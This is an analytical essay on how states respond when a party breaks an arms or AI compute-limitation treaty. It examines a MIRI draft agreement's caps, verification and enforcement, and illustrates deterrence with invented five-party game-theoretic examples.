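The formula leaves out leakage, which turns the exchange of data from a benefit into a danger, and the hope that the defector will come back. Both probably mattered. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits since 1914 and finds that they are often temporary, so NATO's long wait for Russia was not obviously foolish.

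The model also allows each party only to stay and comply or to leave, whereas Azerbaijan exceeded its ceilings and remained a party. Finus notes that economists usually study participation and cheating separately, and that models of participation assume that members comply. That assumption is a serious gap for arms treaties with little slack. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington naval treaty as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for instance, exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent.

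### A model built after the outcomes were known

Norway borders Russia but has stayed in the Mine Ban Convention. The model fits this if we assume that Norway's exposure is low because its border is short and far to the north. If Norway had left, the same border would have been the obvious explanation. Nobody has measured b, c or d for any of these countries, and with three adjustable quantities for each party, the model can fit almost any result.

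The model also takes its terms from each of the five treaties it is supposed to explain, so those treaties cannot test it. Exposure comes from the mine ban, slack from NATO's unused tank allowance, and the release clause from the naval treaties. At best, the model helps to organise the comparison and shows that some explanations are consistent.

A fairer test would set the model's values in advance, using facts anyone can check, such as shared borders, unused allowances and alliances. The model might then predict that if another European NATO member leaves the mine ban because of Russia, Norway will leave before Portugal. If Portugal left first, that would count against the model.

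A larger sample would also help, but the closest one available covers international organizations. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examines 532 of them from 1909 onwards. It finds that, on average, a withdrawal does not make an organization more likely to die, and that even several withdrawals are not strongly linked to its death. The exit of a founding member does raise the risk. The exit of an economically powerful member is associated with survival, possibly because it leads to reforms or leaves a more united group.

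These results make it less likely that one departure usually sets off a chain like the one in group A. But organizations can lose a member without putting the others in physical danger. The African and Malagasy Coffee Organization collapsed in 2007 after leading states withdrew, but the remaining members had no reason to fear an invasion.

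## What proposed AI compute agreements say about a violator and the remaining parties

An agreement to limit the computing power used for AI would be a fairer test of these ideas than the five treaties, because nobody yet knows how it would turn out. There was no known binding agreement of this kind in October 2026, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the articles of one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The researchers want governments to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. They offer the text as an example for negotiators and describe its numbers as guesses.

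### Why the limits would fall on computing power

Governments can count chips, but they cannot easily limit what AI models are able to do, because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the advanced processors inside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs. The largest data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip they use as a unit of measurement, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

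A compute cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips a state may run or how much computation may be used to train one AI model. The MIRI draft caps training computation. It also controls where chips are located and what they are used for, and it lets the treaty's governing council limit how many new chips the parties make each year, but it doesn't set the number a country may own.

### What Washington and Beijing had announced by late November 2026

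After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

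Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

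Bessent described a more specific understanding, that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. None of the written statements from the talks include this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

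None of the published terms limits chips or training, or sets out what happens if a party breaks its word. They resemble the beginning of the staged approach that Scher and colleagues suggest, which starts with confidence-building and transparency and only later imposes a cap. Meanwhile, the two countries are competing over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump and Xi were expected to meet in December for the fourth time that year.

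### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
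| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Running a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only at a declared and monitored site |

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed just below the cluster limit would therefore find it impractical to break the training cap in secret.

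A party would have 120 days after the treaty entered into force to bring its larger clusters into declared sites. It would also give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, listing their locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because such research would let a country do more with the same computation.

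NATO's tank ceilings were far above what its members held, but this cap would leave leading AI developers no slack. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The owners could continue to run these models but could not train successors on the same scale. Every country with a leading AI industry would therefore give something up from the first day, and would notice at once if another stopped doing so.

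### Who decides that a party has broken the agreement

Under Article XI of the draft, any party may raise a concern about another. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to reply. If the reply does not settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. That article begins with a declaration that self-defence may require pre-emptive action to stop a superintelligence.

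The Council needs consensus for any such step, and Article XI does not exclude an accused member from the decision. The Council could act quickly against an ordinary party, since only two governments have to agree. But if China or the United States broke the cap, it could block the finding. It could also block a challenge inspection of its own sites, since that requires consensus too. Enlarging the Council, as the draft allows, would give more governments a veto.

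The UN Security Council had the same difficulty with North Korea in 2003, when China and Russia blocked even a formal statement. North Korea had no veto, but here the vetoes belong to the two countries most able to build the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think no agreement can work without both countries, which is probably right, but it leaves the most dangerous violation without a collective response. They add in their commentary that no agreement can stop a party from taking the actions it considers necessary for its own security. After a deadlock, each government would judge the situation for itself, much as the International Law Commission expected in 1966.

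Article XI does not let a single party suspend its duties toward the violator while the Council deliberates. The Vienna Convention would allow a specially affected party to do so, but normally only after three months' notice, which is very slow for AI. Under the assumptions behind the 16-chip calculation, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Even if the Council decided instantly, an accused party's reply and a challenge inspection could take six days, and the data centre could perform about fifty times that amount of computation in that time. Real training across so many chips is less efficient, and inspectors on site should notice a violation much sooner. Even so, the treaty's procedure is better suited to establishing what happened than to stopping a training run in progress.

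Scher and colleagues recognise that the "breakout time", the interval between a party's decision to cheat and its success, may be too short. If the parties dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose not to propose dismantling because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe monitoring can work.

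### Whether the others would keep their caps

When one party breaks the cap, the others stay bound by it, because Article IV's ban on exceeding the training limits does not depend on what other parties do. The closest equivalent to the naval treaties' release clauses is a power to change the limits. The head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. The wording would permit a higher limit, though the drafters' concern about algorithmic progress suggests they mainly had lower limits in mind.

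Given their view of the danger, Scher and colleagues have a good reason not to release the remaining parties from the cap when one party breaks it. Britain and the United States could answer a large Japanese battleship with one of their own. But Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the country that built it, so a second country that raced to build one would add to the danger without protecting itself. This makes the cap close to what Fitzmaurice called an integral obligation, which a state should observe even if others do not.

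A government that regards AI mainly as a source of power will see an interdependent bargain instead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Such a government could argue that a Chinese violation radically changed every party's position, which is the Vienna Convention's test for suspending a disarmament treaty altogether. Whether the remaining parties kept the cap would thus depend less on its wording than on which of these beliefs their leaders held when someone broke it. The drafters admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

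A compute cap can also weaken without anyone changing it, far more than a ceiling of 1,000 tanks would. According to an estimate the drafters cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If the research restrictions failed and this continued, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP three years later would match one that needed 27 times as much at the start. The parties would have to lower the cap to keep it equally strict, so a violator on the Council could loosen everyone's limits by refusing to agree to a change.

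### Whether the violator would still receive information

Under the CFE Treaty, each party sent its figures directly to the others, so the Dutch government could stop sending its own to Moscow. In the MIRI draft, the parties report to the technical body, which must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. Article X specifies that the body "does not filter or withhold information" from either country.

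If the United States or China broke the agreement, it would still have a right to the other's chip registers and inspection results. The other could withhold its register only by ceasing to report to the technical body, which would be a breach toward every party. The violator's right would also extend to intelligence. If the United States reported a secret Chinese data centre to the technical body, the body would have to pass the report to China, perhaps before inspectors could get there. American officials would probably keep such a discovery to themselves until they were ready to act, although the draft agreement relies on national intelligence services for much of its evidence.

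The CFE allies had to guess whether Belarus was giving their data to Russia. Under the proposed AI compute treaty, the leakage would be part of the design. The drafters want the two powers to be able to verify compliance independently, because neither would trust a body that could hide things from it, so both need equal access for as long as they both comply. A clause ending a party's access once it refused inspections would reduce the problem, but the other power could misuse it by falsely claiming a refusal.

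An ordinary party has less to lose than the two powers because the draft promises it much less information, mainly what the Council chooses to share in its deliberations or provides to help settle a dispute.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could face a milder version of the same difficulty. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel could remain useful in times of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

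### States that stay outside or leave

The draft treats non-parties more harshly than arms treaties usually do. Under Article I, only parties may own AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties, and a presumption of approval for chip sales among parties. A party needs permission to export even ordinary advanced chips to a non-party. Scher and colleagues intend these restrictions as a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent chips inside the treaty area under supervision, but Scher and colleagues suggest ending that too if necessary.

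A party that withdrew would fall under these rules as a non-party, without anyone having to prove a violation. A violator that remained a party would keep its presumption of approval until someone acted against it, and if it sat on the Council, it could obstruct that action. A violator would therefore do best to exceed the cap secretly and remain a party. These rules would reverse the odd result under the Vienna Convention, where the remaining parties can be released sooner when a party cheats than when it withdraws honestly.

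A state could also join, build up a chip industry with the others' help and then leave. To guard against this, the Council must unanimously approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, taking into account the risk that the recipient will withdraw. It may also limit annual chip production so that no party can stockpile enough to shorten its path to superintelligence after leaving.

Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to join as a state. The drafters point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan observes without being a party. Taiwan admits international inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. If a similar side agreement governed Taiwan's part in the chip controls, it would need to cover what happens when a major party defects.

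### Which compute obligations are divisible

The table sorts the main obligations by whether the remaining parties could stop fulfilling them toward a violator while still fulfilling them toward each other. The first column is based on the MIRI draft, except for the exchange of testing methods, which comes from the US–China dialogue.

| Obligation | Type | What withholding it from one party would involve |
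|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Indivisible | Impossible; a party that exceeds it does so toward everyone |
| Keeping large clusters at declared sites | Indivisible | Impossible for the same reason |
| Limit on annual chip production | Indivisible | Impossible for the same reason |
| Research restrictions | Indivisible | Impossible; a discovery does not affect only one country |
| Chip sales | Divisible | Exporters can simply refuse to sell |
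| Remote access to chips | Divisible | Data centres can turn away the violator's users |
| Chip registers and monitoring data | Divisible in principle | The technical body would have to stop forwarding them, which the draft forbids for the United States and China |
| Inspections | Divisible in principle | The others would have to exclude the violator's inspectors, but the draft requires American and Chinese approval for monitored training |
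| Exchange of testing methods and safety research | Divisible | Easy for future work; impossible for anything already shared |

The draft requires inspectors from both powers to sign off on any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in the treaty area. If China broke the cap and the other parties expelled its inspectors from their data centres, nobody could lawfully approve these runs. If the inspectors stayed, they could block the other parties' permitted work by refusing to sign, while China ignored the limits at home. The parties would need a rule for replacing a violator's inspectors, for example with a team from another member.

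Chip sales are the easiest of these to withhold, because the draft allows parties to sell to each other but does not require it. An exporter could stop selling to a violator without breaching Article VI or needing a finding from the Council. Germany and Poland, by contrast, had to find a legal ground before they could stop sending treaty data. The American restrictions of November 2026 show that a government can already deny one country chips and remote access without a treaty. But a country already under an embargo has fewer sales left to lose if it later breaks a compute cap. The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the H200s it could still buy under licence, as it tried to build its own chips.

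## What a violator of an AI compute agreement would face if the others stayed together

Refusing to sell chips is only one possible response to a violation, and research on compute agreements offers little evidence on how well any response would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the enforcement measures in eight proposals, but its analysis ends when a violation is detected and does not specify what response would deter one. Fred Iklé made the same complaint about the arms control debate in 1961.

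The remaining parties could respond in five ways. They could all drop their caps, which would be a general collapse. They could keep their caps unchanged, as most CFE members did with their ceilings for almost sixteen years after Russia suspended its participation. They could raise the caps together, as Britain, France and the United States did for battleships in 1938. They could keep the caps and deny the violator chips, much as the UN embargoes denied North Korea certain goods. Or they could both raise the caps and deny the violator chips, which has no precedent in the five treaties.

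### An example with five parties

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Five parties each run 1 unit of compute under the cap. Each wants a decisive lead in AI, large enough that the others could no longer resist it. A party's chance of such a lead is its share of all compute, multiplied by the chance that no catastrophe happens first. If everyone complies, no catastrophe happens and each party has a 0.20 chance of eventually gaining the lead. A party that cares only about this chance will break the agreement if it expects doing so to raise the chance above 0.20.

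One party then breaks the cap and builds 5 units. If the agreement collapses, the largest of the others builds 10 units and the other three build 2 each. The violator then has 5 of the 21 units, and with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, its chance is 5/21 × 0.7, or 0.17. The table gives the same calculation for each response. The last column assumes that the members of a joint project share its lead equally.

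| Response | Violator's units | Others' units | Risk of catastrophe | Violator's chance | Each remaining party's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed; all comply | 1 | 4 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| General collapse | 5 | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 30% | 0.17 | 0.33 for the largest, 0.07 for the rest |
| Caps unchanged | 5 | 4 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Caps raised for a joint project | 5 | 12 | 20% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
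| Caps unchanged, chips denied | 1.5 | 4 | 5% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Joint project and denial | 1.5 | 12 | 15% | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In 1938 the three navies each built their own ships, whereas here the remaining parties pool their compute. Pooling doesn't change the violator's share. It affects the violator only by changing the risk, which should be lower if four governments aren't also racing each other.

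If the others keep their caps, the violator's chance rises from 0.20 to 0.50. A joint project or denial alone removes most of that gain, but the violator still does slightly better than if it had complied. General collapse would deter it, but would expose everyone to a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Only a joint project combined with denial leaves the violator far worse off while keeping the risk of catastrophe below 30 per cent.

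A joint project of J units is enough by itself to deter a violator only if 5/(5 + J) × 0.8 is below 0.20, so J must exceed 15. The same four parties would build only 16 units in an unrestrained race, so the project would need almost everything they could build. Denial that limits the violator to v units is enough by itself only if v/(v + 4) × 0.95 is below 0.20, so v must stay below about 1.07. The violator could then exceed its cap by only about 7 per cent.

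If the others use both measures, each can be much more modest. If denial holds the violator to 1.5 units and the risk stays at 5 per cent, the others need only about 5.6 units between them. Each would raise its cap from 1 unit to 1.4, or about 40 per cent. By comparison, the naval powers raised their limit on battleships by a little under 30 per cent.

### Whether the others would carry out the threat

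A threat deters only if the violator expects the others to carry it out. After a violation, each remaining party has a chance of 0.17 under denial alone and 0.19 if they also build the 12-unit project. Building it would triple the risk of catastrophe, from 5 to 15 per cent, for that small gain.

The example so far gives no value to survival without a lead, though any government would value it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that pause advanced AI and values survival at a quarter of full strategic control, but acknowledges having no evidence to guide the choice. If survival is worth 0.25 in the five-party example and a decisive lead adds 1, complying yields 0.45. A violator gets 0.50 under denial alone and 0.31 under both measures. But the remaining parties now slightly prefer denial alone (0.41) to both (0.40), so the violator can foresee that they will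 use only denial, which does not deter it.

Gan finds a stronger version of this problem. If a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart its own programme, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race more survivable.

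The smaller increase, to 1.4 units each, would largely avoid this difficulty. If it added no risk, the remaining parties would prefer it to denial alone even when they value survival, and it would still deter violations. But that condition is hard to meet, because the cap exists to stop training that the parties consider dangerous.

### Other figures for the risk

Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe would be, so it matters which results depend on the invented percentages. For a violator that cares only about the lead, breaking the agreement stops paying when the risk exceeds:

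- 16 per cent under general collapse
- 27 per cent under denial alone
- 32 per cent under a joint project alone
- 64 per cent if the others keep their caps unchanged

With both measures in place, the violator has only a ninth of all compute and does worse than if it had complied, even if there is no risk.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent risk, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that figure, general collapse leaves the violator with slightly more than 0.20 and no longer deters. For development at full speed, Gan uses 75 per cent, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also uses 25 per cent as a lower case. At 75 per cent, nobody gains by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do. At 25 per cent, the violator still gains a little under denial alone or a joint project alone.

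The violator does best if the caps stay unchanged and worst if denial and the joint project are combined. These are the firmest results, and they hold at every level of risk, as long as the level is the same for all five responses. The ranking of the two measures used alone is less certain. In the table, the joint project leaves the violator with less than denial does, but only because the project carries more risk; at equal risk, denial is harsher.

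A government's decision depends on its own estimate of the risk, so the same response could deter one government but not another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome they find if each firm responds only to the current state of the race. When the danger is high, only restraint is stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can persist, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

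The risk of catastrophe would also change while the agreement was in force. In Gan's simulations, it is 80 per cent if both countries race immediately, 27 per cent if they first pause for a year of safety research, and 7 per cent if they pause for two. If governments believed such figures, progress in safety would make a later violation more attractive, because the violator would be more likely to survive if it succeeded. The risk falls this steeply only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme; otherwise, it is still 79 per cent after a two-year pause.

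### Late detection and hidden chips

The table assumes that the others detect the violation in time. If they detect it early and respond with both measures, the violator's chance is 0.09. If they don't, and their caps are still unchanged when the violator gets ahead, its chance is 0.50. On these figures, breaking the agreement leaves the violator worse off only if the probability of timely detection exceeds 74 per cent.

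In Gan's model, a 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating, because a successful breakout is worth only a little more than cooperation (3.2 against 2.5), while a cheat who is caught falls to 1.0. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. It complies because the gamble is no better than cooperating, so a government that misjudged the odds might still try.

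The longer the agreement lasts, the less time there is to respond to a violation. In Gan's main case, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. If the country that is behind secretly resumed at once, it would catch up in 12 months. But both countries' stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a secret programme that began a year later would need 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. Detecting the programme in time therefore requires more and more monitoring. With Gan's illustrative values, after about month 19 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to the pause.

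In Gan's model, the end comes in month 11 rather than month 19 if the stock of compute doubles every three months instead of every six. A compute agreement that also limited chip production would therefore gain time. However, the model has only two countries and assumes no false alarms.

Hidden chips are a particular problem for denial because an embargo stops new deliveries but doesn't remove the chips a violator already has. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that most of the rest could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If five parties divided all 20.2 million equally, 1 unit would be about 4 million chips. Denial alone would fail if the violator had about 270,000 chips above its cap, roughly a quarter of the million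 unaccounted for.

A state would have trouble hiding that many chips in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100s on one site would be hard to conceal, though they cannot rule it out. But the state could spread the chips across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that about 500 existing data centres have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s each. Many of these could host part of a distributed cluster without new construction. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so searches based on electricity use become less effective.

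For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) similarly expect that spreading training over many small sites would weaken inspections, but that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a violation.

Denial might also work on chips the violator already had, if they were designed for it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate. If the others refused to renew it, the violator could fall below the 1 unit it had when it complied, and denial alone would then deter it. The parties would have to install such chips while they were still on good terms, and the violator would have a strong incentive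 to tamper with them afterwards. Without licences, denial works more slowly. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *Article VI* of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a violator's stock would shrink with time, but Gan's response windows are much shorter.

### Algorithms and stolen models

The example treats a unit of compute as equally useful to everyone, but a violator with better algorithms could get more out of each unit. If it were held to 1.5 units but used them twice as efficiently as the others, its chance under denial alone would rise from 0.26 to 0.41. The two measures together would still deter it until it was about 2.5 times as efficient as the others. If it continued its research in secret and the others learned nothing new, it would reach that point in about ten months at the rate of improvement the MIRI drafters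 cite, a factor of three each year.

Stolen models could matter more, because the violator would obtain the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without doing the training, and would need chips only to run the model and develop it further. A joint project would increase this danger, because its models would be the most valuable to steal.

Gan's calculations suggest that security at AI laboratories could delay a follower more than an embargo would. Halving the rate at which ideas spread from the leading country to the follower delays catching up by 2.9 months, compared with 1.3 months for halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might do. But the result depends on Gan's scenario, in which about 80 per cent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. Nobody has measured that share, and a follower that relied mainly on its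 own research would be more vulnerable to a shortage of chips.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that even threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects could stop progress permanently, because some progress does not depend on large clusters. They expect such threats to slow a rival down, but warn that they could lead to military escalation. Denying chips to a violator has the same limit, but a much smaller risk of war.

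Aarne and Petrie support hardware controls by arguing that algorithms that let a small cluster do more usually help a large one too, so whoever has more chips should stay ahead and can use stronger models for defence. But the remaining parties' larger total stock of chips protects them much less if they keep a cap on training while the violator improves its methods. That is a reason to raise the cap to some extent, or at least to prepare to do so.

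### Whether a joint project would hold together

Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project only as a possible condition for one day lifting the restrictions, along with years of proven success in making AI safe. Parties that started one in response to a violation would have to do so without that record and under time pressure. In the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races often ended in last-minute negotiations between the United States and China, which usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. In 1938, the naval powers needed three months to agree on a single number, although they were on friendly terms and already had a procedure to follow under a release clause. Parties to a compute agreement would probably need to settle the project's size, location and control before anyone broke the cap.

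The members would also have to trust each other not to use what they learned from the joint project in programmes of their own. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for a while, because the delay lets one build a larger lead before the other can respond. Close rivals have less time to respond in any case. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it has little compute of its own, but only 4.4 months if it has as much as the leader. The joint project would tend to create close rivals by giving all its members similar knowledge.

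As a possible safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting each group of states switch off much of the others' compute by refusing to renew operating licences. This could protect members of a joint project from each other. Aarne and Petrie also see it as a way for lagging states to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. But if the violator kept its own power to refuse licences, it could shut down the project meant to contain it. The others would need to exclude it from the system first, which it would expect them to do.

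### Who would leave first

In the example, the party that could build 10 units is the most likely to leave. Its chance is 0.20 if everyone complies, 0.19 in an equal joint project with denial, and 0.33 if the agreement collapses. If only this party left the project and the other three went back to 1 unit each, it would have 10 of 14.5 units and a chance of 0.48, even with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. Another party's violation would give it an excuse to leave, which was already in its interest.

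The others could offer the largest party more than an equal share of a joint project. A joint project with denial has a total chance of 0.76. If the largest party received 44 per cent of this chance, it would do as well as in a collapse, and the three smaller parties would have 0.14 each, twice what they would have in a collapse. A bargain is therefore possible, but the smaller parties would have to accept a project in which one country had almost half the control. To stop the largest party from leaving on its own, they would have to offer it more than 60 per cent.

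The three small parties lose most from a general collapse. Each could gain by breaking its cap while the others stayed, but none could win a race that everyone joined. The states most exposed to Russia left the mine ban first because they thought mines would help defend them whatever other countries did. Compute is different, since two units would be little defence against 10.

The order could be different if the largest party feared a catastrophe more. In the example, it would prefer an equal joint project with denial to a collapse if it valued survival almost as highly as the lead. Roussel and colleagues model two states and identify conditions in which the country in front stops because it fears losing control of AI, while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake. When the two are almost level, both are more likely to race. The United States and China may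 be close to that position. Chris McGuire, the former American official, said at a panel that the United States was ahead but that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA.

A member that wanted to leave might also avoid doing so lawfully. Article XV of the same online draft would require a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory under international supervision. A state that complied would leave without the means to build dangerous AI, so this draft, like MIRI's, makes secret cheating more attractive than lawful withdrawal.

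### A violator that has or makes the most chips

If the party with 10 units is the violator, most of the responses in the table fail. Its chance is 0.64 if the others keep their caps and 0.33 after a general collapse. A joint project would need more than 30 units to deter it without denial, but the other four parties could build only 11 between them, so they would depend entirely on holding it close to its original 1 unit.

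Whether they could do so depends on who makes the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is concentrated enough to control. It relies on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and only three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States). Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to stay this concentrated for the coming years, and believe that nobody can yet build a secret factory for leading chips.

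No country has the whole chip supply chain at home, so even the United States would be vulnerable if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all refused to supply it. But all three rely on the United States for their security, and they would have to act against it together and quickly. China already faces restrictions from several of these suppliers, so cutting it off would be politically easier.

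A violator that supplied chips or parts could also respond to the embargo by refusing to sell them to the remaining parties. Those parties might then be unable to build a joint project at all, in which case they could do no better than keep their caps unchanged.

### How a violator could divide the others

The violator does best if the others keep their caps and go on selling it chips, so it would try to delay their response. It could deny the violation and demand proof, or call it a temporary suspension and offer talks about returning. After 2007, NATO's members kept their ceilings for years, partly because they hoped Russia would come back. A violator of a compute cap might need the others to wait only a few months.

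Aarne and Petrie describe how a government could send some of its chips to a secret data centre and blame thieves or smugglers for the loss. This excuse works only if chips do sometimes disappear, so better tracking would make it less believable. Cautious governments might still hesitate to start a dangerous joint project over a few thousand lost chips, and the violator could then do it again.

If the others identified the violation, the violator could try to persuade the largest of them to leave. In the example, its chance is 0.09 while the project and the embargo are both in place. If the largest party left and built 10 units, the project and the embargo ended, and the other three went back to 1 unit each, the violator would have 5 of 18 units and a chance of 0.19, at a 30 per cent risk. That is slightly less than if it had complied, but twice its chance against the others united. It might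 therefore encourage the largest party to race, even though the two would be rivals.

Smaller parties might accept a promise of access to the violator's AI. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state which loses the race may still benefit from the winner's technology. A party with a 0.10 or 0.17 chance of leading could reasonably prefer a guaranteed share of the violator's gains, if it trusted the promise. The violator would find it hard to earn that trust after breaking an agreement, but it could offer some access in advance.

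A member friendly to the violator could help it without leaving the agreement. Under denial alone, if that member secretly lent the violator half of its own unit, the violator's chance would rise from 0.26 to 0.35. The two measures together are more robust, because the violator would need about 1.7 extra units to do as well as it would by complying. That is more than half of one member's equal share in the joint project, and the other members would probably notice it was missing.

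Information would be harder to protect. Belarus could have told Russia how many tanks NATO's members had, but those figures go out of date. If a member of a joint AI project were friendly to the violator, it could copy the weights of the project's best model and pass them on, so the violator would get the model without having to train it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that special chips could keep a model's weights from leaving a group of approved machines, and could block forbidden training even if the chips were smuggled abroad. These protections would have to withstand attack by governments with physical access to the chips, and research on them is still at an early stage.

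The others could exclude a suspected friend of the violator from the project, as NATO's members could have excluded Belarus from their data exchange. In the example, this weakens deterrence only a little at first. With 9 units in the project, 1 outside it and 1.5 in the violator's hands, the violator's chance rises from 0.09 to 0.11. But the excluded party's chance falls from 0.19 to 0.07, which gives it a reason to change sides. If it could build 3 units in partnership with the violator, the two would share a chance of 0.28, compared with a total of 0.18 if they acted separately. The others could reduce that gain by denying chips to both, if they did so before the excluded party bought them.
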